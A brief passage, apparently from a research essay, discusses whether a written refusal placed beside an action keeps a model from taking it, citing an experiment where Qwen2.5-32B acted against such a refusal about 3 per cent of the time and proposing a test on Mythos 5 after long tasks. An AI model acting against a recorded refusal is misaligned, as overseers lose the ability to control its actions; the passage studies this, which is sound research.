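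If that is right, putting the judgement into the task itself should help. In Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, Qwen2.5-32B acted against a refusal only about 3 per cent of the time when the refusal appeared just above the action in the same text. But Qwen2.5-32B is a much weaker model than Mythos 5, and it had only two tools to choose from and one step to take. Researchers could test directly whether a written refusal would still restrain a model like Mythos 5 after ten hours of work.
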